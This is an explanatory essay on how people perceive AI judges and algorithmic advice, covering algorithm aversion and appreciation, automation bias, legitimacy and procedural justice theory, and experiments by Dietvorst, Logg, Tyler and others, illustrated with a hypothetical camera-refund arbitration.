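# How people judge rulings made by AI: algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and automation bias

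## What it means to accept a ruling, and how researchers measure it

AI systems now decide, or help to decide, many questions that people used to decide themselves. Software drafts arbitration awards, electronic systems call balls out at tennis tournaments, and AI systems grade the work of other AI systems. In criminal courts the machine's role is mostly advisory. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews judges' use of risk assessments in pretrial release, sentencing and parole. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports that Chinese courts have gone further and introduced software that formulates judgments for human judges from past decisions. An *AI judge*, in a broad sense, is any AI system whose output settles a case or dispute, whether in court, arbitration, sport or the grading of another AI system. Psychologists, lawyers and engineers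 study whether people think such output is fair, whether they follow it and whether they check it.

For an experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote a story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who pays an online retailer $2,500 for a camera and finds what looks like a smudge on the lens that will not wipe off. The retailer promises refunds for damaged goods, but its staff see nothing wrong in his photographs. The purchase terms send all disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. The ruling depends on whether the lens has a smudge and whether the photographs are discoloured. John loses in every version of the story, but a human arbitrator decides in some versions and an algorithm in others. The facts are the same, and the text presents both decision-makers as highly competent.

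John may accept the ruling in some ways and not in others. He presumably dislikes it in either version, since he wanted his money back. He may still think that the arbitrator did the job properly, looked at the photographs and let him have his say. That is a view about *procedural justice*, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. He will also have a view on whether this arbitrator should have been deciding the case at all. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed, which may differ from whether it has that right. John must also decide what to do next. He could try to dispute the credit card charge, hire a lawyer or let the matter drop. Letting it drop is compliance, but people comply for many reasons, and John might do so only because a lawyer would cost more than the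 camera.

People can easily hold some of these attitudes without the others. John might think the procedure sloppy but concede that he agreed to it, or think the algorithm scrupulous but deny that a machine may rule on him at all. Chen and colleagues draw on long-running psychological research in which litigants who think the procedure was fair are more likely to recognise the tribunal's authority and comply with its decision. But ratings of fairness do not measure obedience. The participants in the refund experiment were onlookers with no money at stake. They read a story in which John loses in every version, so the outcome cannot explain any difference in their ratings. They then answered questions about the procedure's fairness, thoroughness and accuracy, and about whether the decider understood John and gave him a chance to speak. Nobody asked them whether the algorithm had a right to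 rule, or whether John should do as it said.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although an attitude is an evaluation and acceptance, as the review uses the term, is a willingness to use the technology. "Trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) describes the same problem with "reliance", which researchers define and measure in several inconsistent ways. A headline claim that people reject AI judges therefore means little unless readers know which question those people answered.

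### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

*Algorithm aversion* is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good, or rating the algorithm lower for the same performance. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which they tried to explain why forecasters so often choose a human over a statistical model that predicts better. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* leaves out the condition about quality and defines the term as a conscious or unconscious reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations. That definition includes people who sensibly ignore an algorithm that is usually wrong. Some academics also use the term more loosely. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm after they see it err, but other researchers have cited them for a general distrust of algorithms.

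Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) made that last complaint in *Algorithm appreciation*, where they also named the opposite tendency. People show algorithm appreciation when they give more weight to the same advice or decision if they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong directive without verifying it or despite other information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In one of Skitka's flight simulations, participants knew that their gauges were always right and that their automated aid was not. The aid gave six directives that the other instruments contradicted, and participants still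 followed an average of 3.92 of them.

One person can show all three tendencies in different roles. Suppose John loses a claim decided by an algorithm. He shows algorithm aversion if he thinks the ruling is less fair than he would have thought an identical ruling from a human. A month earlier, before he filed the claim, he thought he had a 70% chance of winning, and then he received an outside estimate of 30%. He shows algorithm appreciation if he would lower his own estimate to 60% when he believes the outside estimate came from a person, but to 50% when he believes it came from software. Now suppose John works at the arbitration centre, where an algorithm drafts the awards and he signs them. This is a *hybrid procedure*, in which a machine recommends and a human keeps the final decision. A draft about another customer's camera states that the lens is clean, but the photograph in the file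 shows a smudge. If John signs without opening the file, he shows automation bias by making an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation. If the algorithm had also overlooked a second defect and John had missed it too, that would have been an error of omission.

These terms do not show that John is inconsistent, because each makes a different comparison. Aversion is relative to a human who performs no better, appreciation is relative to the same advice under another label, and automation bias is relative to what the reviewer would have learned by checking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe over-reliance and under-reliance as "antithetical forms of miscalibrated trust". That seems right for one person using one machine for one task, but a single level of trust cannot describe a person in general, since John would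 need several levels at once.

Appreciation is not an error in itself either. Logg and colleagues point out that a person with one randomly chosen adviser should generally move their estimate about halfway towards the advice, but that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way. John moved a quarter of the way for the person and half of the way for the software, so by this standard his mistake was giving the person's advice too little weight.

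### Believed legitimacy and actual legitimacy

Even if everyone who read about John's case agreed that the algorithm had every right to decide it, the algorithm might still have no such right. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to describe what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people under it have a certain kind of faith in it. Philosophers and lawyers usually mean that a regime is justified, which faith alone cannot establish. Fallon's *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005) distinguishes legal, sociological and moral concepts of legitimacy, and John's case raises all three. The sociological question is whether people believe in the arbitrator. The legal question is whether the contract and the law of arbitration allow an algorithm to be one.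 One might also object morally to any machine that rules on a person. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, asks whether the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a human judge. A poll could not settle that question. Lefley looks for guidance to human dignity and the protection it gives against dehumanisation.

A correct decision is not necessarily legitimate either. In an example from the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005), a court decides a lawsuit by tossing a coin. The decision is illegitimate even if the coin favours the party who would have won a fair trial, while an incorrect decision from a proper court can be legitimate. Reliability may still matter a good deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is normally justified when people act better on the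 reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. On this account, an algorithm that is good at spotting smudges has something in its favour, whatever John thinks of it. One that people merely obey has only what Raz calls de facto authority. People may obey for reasons that have little to do with the machine's merits. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that machine output can acquire authority through delegation and the rules of an organisation.

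People's belief that a decider has the right to rule does not establish that it does, because beliefs can be false. Participants in the refund experiment read that the decider was competent, but a company could print the same sentence about an incompetent system. The public may also reject a tribunal that is fully entitled to decide, so a court administrator could not use a philosopher's proof of that entitlement to predict how many people will turn up, pay or appeal.

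The political theorist David Beetham objects to wholly separating whether power is legitimate from whether people believe it is. In his view, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is more than their approval of it. On this view, surveys have a modest moral use because they can show what standards people would want a judge to meet. But a high rating does not justify a judge's power, since people can be wrong about whether that judge meets their standards.

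*Human-washing* is nominal human review that makes a flawed automated decision look legitimate. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) raise this worry in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* because, in their experiments, adding a human with the final say improved fairness ratings even when that human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

### How to read the experiments

Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments. A survey might show that people who distrust courts also dislike AI judges, but it is hard to tell from a survey what causes what. Experiments can identify causes through random assignment. In a *vignette experiment*, participants read randomly varied versions of a short story and rate what happens in it. Because participants are assigned at random to read about the human arbitrator or the algorithm,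 the two groups should be alike, on average, in age, politics and bad experiences with online shops. If their ratings differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the difference in the stories is the cause.

Researchers can also vary what people have seen and observe what they do instead of asking for a rating. In the first of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to forecast how well business students would do. They randomly assigned participants to first see results from a statistical model, from their own forecasts, from both or from neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. This choice shows whether people rely on an algorithm when money is at stake, but not whether they think it is fair.

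Researchers can also vary what people are told about a partner separately from what the partner is. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Some played with a human and some with a bot, and the experimenters told some the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people learned they were dealing with a bot. Researchers who compared only honestly labelled partners would not have seen the advantage.

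In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees one version, as in the refund case, while in a *within-subjects* design, each participant sees them all. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each participant's answers can be compared with one another, but it also shows participants what the experimenter is interested in, and the order of the versions can affect their answers. Which design is more realistic depends on whose reaction one wants to predict. A between-subjects design is closer to the situation of John, who meets a single arbitrator and has nothing to compare it with, and a within-subjects design is closer to that of a legislator choosing between human and automated arbitration. The choice of design can change a result, but it doesn't always. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation whether people saw the two sources together or separately.

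Fairness ratings usually run from 1 to 7. In the refund experiment, participants rated how much they agreed that the decision-maker's procedure was fair, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The *human-AI fairness gap* is the difference in fairness ratings when the same proceeding is run by a human and by an AI system. Chen and colleagues found an average gap of 0.466 points across the refund case and two criminal cases, with 1,710 participants.

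A half-point difference between two averages is large if nearly everybody answers 5, but not especially large if the answers are spread across the scale. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is the standardised effect size, *d*.

An experiment by Logg and colleagues makes a convenient example. People guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The researchers recorded how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.45 when the label on the advice was an algorithm and 0.30 when it was other people. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.35, or about 0.36 taken together. So:

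*d* = (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.36 ≈ 0.42

By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The same calculation works for the fairness gap. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated difference, is 0.097. With groups of equal size, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, and 0.466 divided by 2 gives a *d* of roughly 0.23. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about a human decider would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about an algorithm 56 or 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but many people who read about the algorithm thought its procedure fairer than many others thought the human's. The values 0.42 and 0.23 share only their units, because the first concerns how far people shift their own guess and the second concerns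 how they rate somebody else's arbitrator.

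## The theory of procedural justice and what it predicts for a machine judge

People mind losing a case less if they think the procedure was fair. Psychologists have documented this since the 1970s, and researchers studying AI judges now ask many of the same questions. For example, Chen and colleagues asked whether the arbitrator gave John Smith a chance to speak. Two researchers at the University of North Carolina had made that chance central to their theory almost fifty years earlier.

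### Process control and decision control

The two were the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who published the book *Procedural Justice* in 1975 and the article *A Theory of Procedure* in 1978. They classified procedures by who controls what. *Decision control* is the power to determine the outcome. *Process control* is power over the information on which the decision rests. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, points out that this includes investigating evidence as well as presenting it. Two people who bargain with each other have both kinds of control. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge has both. In an adversarial trial, the judge still decides, but the parties gather and present most of the evidence. John gave up decision control when he accepted the retailer's arbitration clause. He has some process control if he chooses which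 photographs to send, and more if he may also get a technician to inspect the lens.

Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the book in 1977, describe an experiment in which participants faced a charge of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each participant then went through an adversarial or inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Participants and observers both preferred the adversarial procedure. In another study, students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it too, although French and German courts do not use it.

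A judge decides in both kinds of trial, so decision control cannot explain the preference. According to Bobocel and Gosse's 2015 review, *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker found that people preferred process control because they thought it fairer. Later researchers repeatedly found that people are more willing to accept even a bad outcome when they have a chance to give input. The psychologist Robert Folger renamed process control "voice", and most of the literature now uses that term.

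One of the book's smaller findings is a reason to be cautious about experiments like the refund case. The adversarial procedure differed from the inquisitorial one in three ways: it had two lawyers instead of one, the lawyers sided with their clients, and the clients chose them. Each of these features raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but observers cared only about the second lawyer. People who read about John's arbitration are also observers, so they may overlook things that John would care about.

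Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the experiments showed much about real courts. College students might be less willing than other adults to let somebody else decide, and the experiments sometimes parodied the inquisitorial judge. In real European courts, the parties' lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. The preference for adversarial trials is also less universal than it first seemed. Sevier cites later work in which Americans thought the adversarial system was fairer, while Dutch participants favored the inquisitorial one. Perhaps people's ratings partly reflect what they are used to. If so, some of a machine judge's disadvantage would come from its novelty and should wear off.

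Thibaut and Walker thought that who should control the process depends on the kind of dispute. When everyone gains from a correct answer, as they supposed scientists do, they wanted a central investigator in charge. When one side gains what the other loses, they thought that fairness mattered more than truth and that the parties should present their own cases. They put all litigation in this category. Sevier found that the public disagrees. His participants thought that a murder case in which the killer's identity was disputed was mainly about truth, whereas a dispute that depends on comparing someone's conduct with that of a reasonable person was mainly about justice. They also thought that inquisitorial procedures put accuracy first, and they were more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure suited the dispute.

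If people think of a machine judge as an especially thorough investigator, they should mind it less in John's case, which depends on whether a lens has a smudge, than in a case about whether a driver was careless. This prediction extrapolates from Sevier, who compared procedures rather than human and machine judges.

### Leventhal's six criteria

Gerald Leventhal, another social psychologist, became interested in procedure through studying how people divide rewards. In 1980 he proposed six criteria by which people might judge a procedure for dividing them. The table lists each criterion with a question John might ask.

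| Criterion | What it requires | John's question |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The procedure works the same way for different people and at different times | Would another customer with the same photographs lose too? |
| Bias suppression | Self-interest and narrow preconceptions do not affect the decision | Does the retailer choose and pay for the algorithm? |
| Accuracy | The decision rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible | Can the algorithm tell a smudge from a reflection? |
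| Correctability | There is a way to change or reverse a wrong decision | Can I appeal? |
| Representativeness | The procedure reflects the concerns of everyone the decision affects | Did anyone consider what buyers need from it? |
| Ethicality | The procedure fits the moral values of the person judging it | Is it right for a machine to rule on people at all? |

Leventhal was mostly speculating, as Bobocel and Gosse note, though later studies supported his criteria. He expected people to weight them differently in different settings.

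In theory a machine does fairly well here, because software can apply one rule to every customer and has no ties to the retailer. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) counted four earlier studies of how important the criteria were, and all four found that consistency mattered most. But Tyler's own study did not. He interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found seven judgments that independently contributed to whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: whether the authorities were trying to be fair, whether they were honest, whether they behaved ethically, whether people could put their side, how good the decisions were, whether there was a way to correct errors, and whether there was bias. Consistency was not among them. A plausible reason is that people with a single court case rarely learn how other people's cases went.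 If so, the people a machine rules on can hardly see its most obvious strength, and John would have to trust the arbitration centre's claim that its software is consistent.

The item about trying to be fair causes more trouble. It concerns motives, and on most views an algorithm has none.

### Respect and obedience

Tom Tyler, who conducted the Chicago interviews, and Allan Lind made motives central to the theory. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they criticized earlier theorists for assuming that people want fair procedures only because such procedures produce good results. Lind and Tyler thought that people also use procedures as evidence of their own standing, an idea they called the group-value model. People infer whether the community regards them as full members from whether a judge hears them out politely or brushes them off.

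Tyler then connected fair treatment with obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He argued that people obey primarily because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, so lawmakers should try to deserve respect rather than instill fear. In his account, people judge an authority by four things, which Peluso Lopes (2025) sets out for AI courts in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*. Voice is the chance to present evidence and arguments. Neutrality is even-handed treatment based on facts. Standing, or respect, means the authority treats people politely and takes their rights seriously. Trust is the belief that the authority means well and is trying to be fair.

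In the studies that Bobocel and Gosse review, people's satisfaction with a particular result depended more on whether the result seemed fair, while their support for leaders and institutions depended more on whether the procedure seemed fair. If a machine judge's procedure seems unfair to John, it might therefore make little difference to how he feels about his $2,500 but still lower his opinion of the arbitration centre. A company that only asks customers whether they are satisfied with their rulings could miss this loss of support.

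### Why voice matters

There are two explanations of why people want a say. Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation is that having a say gives people indirect control over the outcome. John wants to send photographs because they may get him his money back. Lind and Tyler's relational explanation is that people value a hearing as a sign that they matter.

Some evidence clearly favours the instrumental explanation. In *Procedure* (1976), LaTour, Houlden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gave some participants a case the evidence supported and others a case it did not. Participants with good evidence were keener to let a third party control both the evidence and the decision, while those with bad evidence wanted to keep more control themselves. We would expect this if they were thinking about winning. Both groups still liked the adversarial procedure best.

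Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, found a way to separate the explanations. They had 179 undergraduates work towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal, some gave them afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some gave none. The students also received either relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or no information. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but fairer than those who never spoke.

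The experiment suggests that people value voice partly because it lets them influence the decision and partly because it is a mark of respect. Speaking had some benefit even when it came too late to change the outcome, which a purely instrumental explanation would not predict. Timing still mattered more than it should have if voice were only a mark of respect, although asking people in time is arguably more respectful. The students' sense of control accounted for some of the effect of voice, but not all of it. However, the experiment was small and used a laboratory task, and the listener was always human.

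Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, consider the further possibility that people use the fairness of the procedure to estimate how likely it is that the court found the truth, because they can seldom check the facts themselves. This resembles the instrumental explanation, but it also covers people with no stake in the case, such as those who read about John. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, cite the paper as evidence that fair procedures increase legitimacy partly because people expect them to produce more accurate results.

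### What follows for a judge that cannot respect anyone

On the instrumental explanation, it hardly matters if a machine cannot respect anyone, whatever it prints on the screen. John needs an arbitrator whose ruling depends on what he submits and is usually right. A hearing before a machine should therefore raise fairness ratings as much as a hearing before a human, provided people believe their evidence affects the machine's ruling as much as it would a human's. A hearing held after the ruling should not raise fairness ratings at all. The human-AI fairness gap should close once people believe the machine is as accurate as the human, and reverse if they think it is more accurate.

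The relational explanation predicts a worse reception for a machine judge if the respect has to come from the judge. John's hearing would then have only its instrumental value, and late voice would add nothing. A gap would remain between a human and a machine even if everyone knew they were equally accurate, and better engineering would not remove it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach make a similar distinction between how an authority decides and how it treats people. They suggest that an algorithm may seem free of personal bias in its decisions, but that a person whose case it processes as a mere data point may not feel treated with dignity.

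But Lind and Tyler's model is about people's standing in a group, and a group can show respect even if the judge doesn't. The arbitration centre decides whether John gets a hearing, how long it lasts and whether anybody reads his complaint afterwards. The organisational researchers Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued in 1986 that people blame the procedure for rude treatment only if they hold the organisation responsible, and not just the individual who was rude. With a machine judge there is no individual to blame, so John would presumably attribute both courtesies and insults to the centre.

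He might conclude that the centre has found a cheap way to hear people who used to go unheard. Or he might conclude that it doesn't think a $2,500 claim is worth a person's time, and he could hardly avoid that conclusion if customers with larger claims got human arbitrators. On this version of the relational explanation, the size of the fairness gap should depend on who else has to appear before the machine. A tribunal that sends everyone to an algorithm should seem fairer than one that uses the same algorithm but reserves human arbitrators for important people.

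There is also reason to doubt that people will notice the missing respect. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford proposed that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, an idea they called "computers are social actors". In one of their experiments, participants took a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when they answered elsewhere, as if to spare its feelings, although they didn't believe it had any. If people react to judges in the same way, a polite machine that addresses John by name, repeats his argument back to him and explains why it failed should get some of the credit a polite human would get, and late voice should help too.

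Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original politeness experiment in 2023 and found that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. She suggested that the effect may hold only for new kinds of technology. It is more likely with systems that converse fluently than with desktop computers, but people in a courtroom have reason to think hard about who is listening, which may weaken it.

Repeating the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley with a machine setting the goal would distinguish between most of these predictions. A benefit from late voice would count against both the instrumental explanation and the strict relational one, though it would not show whether people were responding to the machine or to the institution behind it. Chen and colleagues found that a hearing before the ruling raised fairness ratings for both the algorithm and the human, but this is less informative because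 all but the strictest relational theory could have predicted it.

### Participation, respect and impartiality

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that adjudication differs from other ways of ordering society, such as voting or contracts, in how people take part in it. The affected party presents proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. He held that anything that makes this participation meaningless "destroys the integrity of adjudication itself", so ratings would not have settled the matter for him. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that automated adjudication is an oxymoron to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons.

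A risk score computed from a defendant's age and record fails that condition, because it gives the defendant no way to present an argument. A language model does accept arguments, and a good argument may change its output. But it may be responding to the wording rather than the reason, and one way to test this is to see whether bad arguments that sound good also sway it. If they do, John's participation is not worth much. Someone who thinks that responding to reasons requires understanding, and that no machine understands anything, will reject the model however well it does on this test. Participants' opinions cannot refute Fuller here, because a party may feel fully heard by a judge who decided the case before the hearing.

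Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, says people ordinarily understand legality to include a chance to interpret the law, relate it to their own circumstances and have an impartial body evaluate their arguments. Law that works this way respects the people it governs, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". This is close to Lind and Tyler's idea of standing, but Waldron's claim is about what law owes people rather than what makes them feel valued. For him, the respect comes from the legal system rather than the judge's feelings. A judge who despises John but weighs his arguments properly has given him most of what Waldron asks for. So a machine need not have the right feelings, but it must evaluate what John argues, which raises Fuller's problem again.

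In 1977 the human rights scholar Anthony D'Amato asked whether computers could and should replace judges. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that lawyers had made the law completely determinable, so that automation would eliminate judicial discretion. He thought such a computer might look more impartial than a human. In the terms of the psychological theory, his case for computer judges relies on neutrality and bias suppression, whereas Fuller and Waldron emphasise voice and respect. A litigant who expects prejudice from human judges might well prefer a computer for the same reasons.

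D'Amato's assumption has not come true. Legal language remains vague at the edges, as Chen and colleagues observe, and judges still have to make value judgments when they apply old concepts to new problems. A machine that makes such judgments has to take a side somewhere, so it is no longer neutral in the way a calculator is. Peluso Lopes objects more generally to contrasting biased judges with objective machines. She argues that AI systems have errors and biases of their own, which are hard to detect and can spread further than one judge's prejudices. These systems may still look impartial, but that appearance may be undeserved.

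### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

Much of the practical interest in fairness ratings comes from Tyler's claim that people are more likely to obey an authority they think is fair. The main objection is that much of the evidence is correlational. People who already respect the police may both describe an encounter with them more kindly and break fewer laws, in which case better treatment would change neither. Obedience might also lead to better treatment, since people who rarely break the law have more pleasant dealings with those who enforce it. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* and concluded that nobody had yet established that the link is causal.

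Tyler partly answered this from the start by interviewing 804 of his Chicago respondents again after a year, which let him take account of their earlier attitudes and behaviour. This makes it less likely that obedience came first, but a lasting trait could still affect both attitudes and behaviour, and the obedience was self-reported. Tyler returned to causal order in *Governing Amid Diversity* (1994), which concerns the legitimacy of government.

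Random assignment answers the objection better, and the laboratory experiments used it. But they mostly establish only the first step, that procedure affects perceived fairness. Field trials come somewhat closer to testing real authority. In Queensland, Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned police to use either their usual approach or a courteous script at roadside breath tests, and drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. When MacQueen and Bradford tried a similar intervention in Scotland, drivers' trust in the police did not rise, and their satisfaction fell.

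The evidence for the first step is therefore good, though less reliable outside the laboratory, and the evidence for the step from fairness to obedience is weaker. If people rate a machine's rulings as less fair than a human's, that is only weak evidence that they will comply with the machine's rulings less willingly.

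## Experiments on advice: when people discount an algorithm and when they prefer it

Tyler interviewed people who had been subject to someone else's authority, but in most experiments on algorithms, participants make the decision themselves. They have a question to answer, a machine offers an answer, and the experimenter records whether they use it. The terms algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation come from these experiments, whose results seemed for a while to contradict each other.

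### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In the first study of their 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 people choose between their own forecasts of business students' success and a statistical model's. Participants and the model used the same eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict the applicant's eventual success as a percentile among classmates. In a practice round of 15 applicants, participants saw results from their own forecasts, the model's or both. A control group skipped this round and saw neither. Participants then earned $1 for each forecast from their chosen source that fell within 5 percentiles of the truth, across ten more applicants.

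The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform their own forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people similarly reluctant to rely on their own forecasts.

The pattern also appeared when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It appeared again when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain it.

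The reaction was partly a reasonable correction. Participants in the control group thought the model would come within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, it did so about 18% of the time. People who had seen only the model's forecasts estimated 28%, which was closer but still too high. But participants were just as wrong about themselves. Their own forecasts were that accurate about 14% of the time, while those who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated 32%. They estimated 37% for the model, so on average they still thought it slightly better than themselves, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

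Perhaps participants expected people to improve. In the later studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but worse at weighing information consistently. Someone who believes this might expect a person to learn from an error but a model to keep making it. That expectation was a poor reason to reject the model here, because participants got no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted, and their average error was about 27 percentiles both in the practice round and afterwards.

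### A little control

If people dislike being unable to correct a machine's mistakes, letting them intervene should make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people who predicted high school students' scores on a mathematics test. All of them read that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model's. That share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

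In a second study, with 816 people online, the researchers varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. That share was 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Two percentiles is very little compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, and participants with that limit changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. It seems that people wanted some control over the forecasts but cared little about the amount.

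This looks like a desire for what Thibaut and Walker called decision control, and it may have little to do with machines. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. In the main studies, token control improved results because it led people to use a model that forecast better than they did. If the model had been worse than its users, the same control would presumably have led them to accept worse forecasts.

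### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues measured reliance on a continuous scale instead of asking for a choice. Their measure, the *weight of advice*, is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves when estimating again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone looks at the photograph from Logg's experiment and guesses that the man weighs 143 pounds. The advice is 163 pounds, and the person's final answer is 152. The weight of advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 9/20, or 0.45, which was the average when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The average was 0.30 when the advice was labeled as coming from other people, which would put the same person's final answer at 149, 3 pounds lower. The researchers recorded a weight of advice of 1 for anyone who overshot the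 advice and 0 for anyone who moved away from it.

The advice was an average of many people's guesses, so the experimenters could truthfully attribute it either to people or to a simple algorithm. Participants also preferred advice labelled as coming from an algorithm in more subjective tasks. When they predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.21 if it was attributed to people. When they predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also offered 119 researchers a bonus for accurately predicting the dating result, and on average the researchers predicted algorithm aversion.

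Even so, people gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, participants read that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. They would have done best to replace their own guesses with the advice, but they moved their guesses only about a third of the way toward it.

The preference for algorithms also shrank when people compared them with their own judgment. In the airline task, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants would rather stake their bonus on a model than on another participant, but only 66% would rather stake it on the model than on themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a high opinion of one's own judgment. Expertise seems to make this worse. Seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than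 those of laypeople given the same advice.

The two research programmes conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Neither had Dietvorst's control groups, who preferred the model or were indifferent. Together, the results suggest that people start with fairly high expectations of an algorithm and lose confidence quickly when they see its errors. People would probably trust an AI judge less at first than a model that guesses people's weight, and its first well-publicised mistake could reduce that trust further.

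### Why people resist

One proposed cause is that people think algorithms suit objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, but not subjective ones, which call for opinion or intuition. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments on this with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they ran online advertisements for financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. The source made little difference for financial advice, with 1.8% of viewers clicking on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

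Finance and dating differ in many ways besides objectivity, so a more convincing experiment kept the task the same and changed its description. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, others that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. When participants had also read that algorithms can compose music and understand emotions, the gap almost disappeared, at 0.40 and 0.36. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, which describes the same research, more people also clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it claimed that data was the best way to choose a partner.

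In these results, people seem impressionable, but not necessarily averse to algorithms in the strict sense. Someone who avoids an algorithm because they think it gives worse dating advice is acting sensibly on a belief that may be true.

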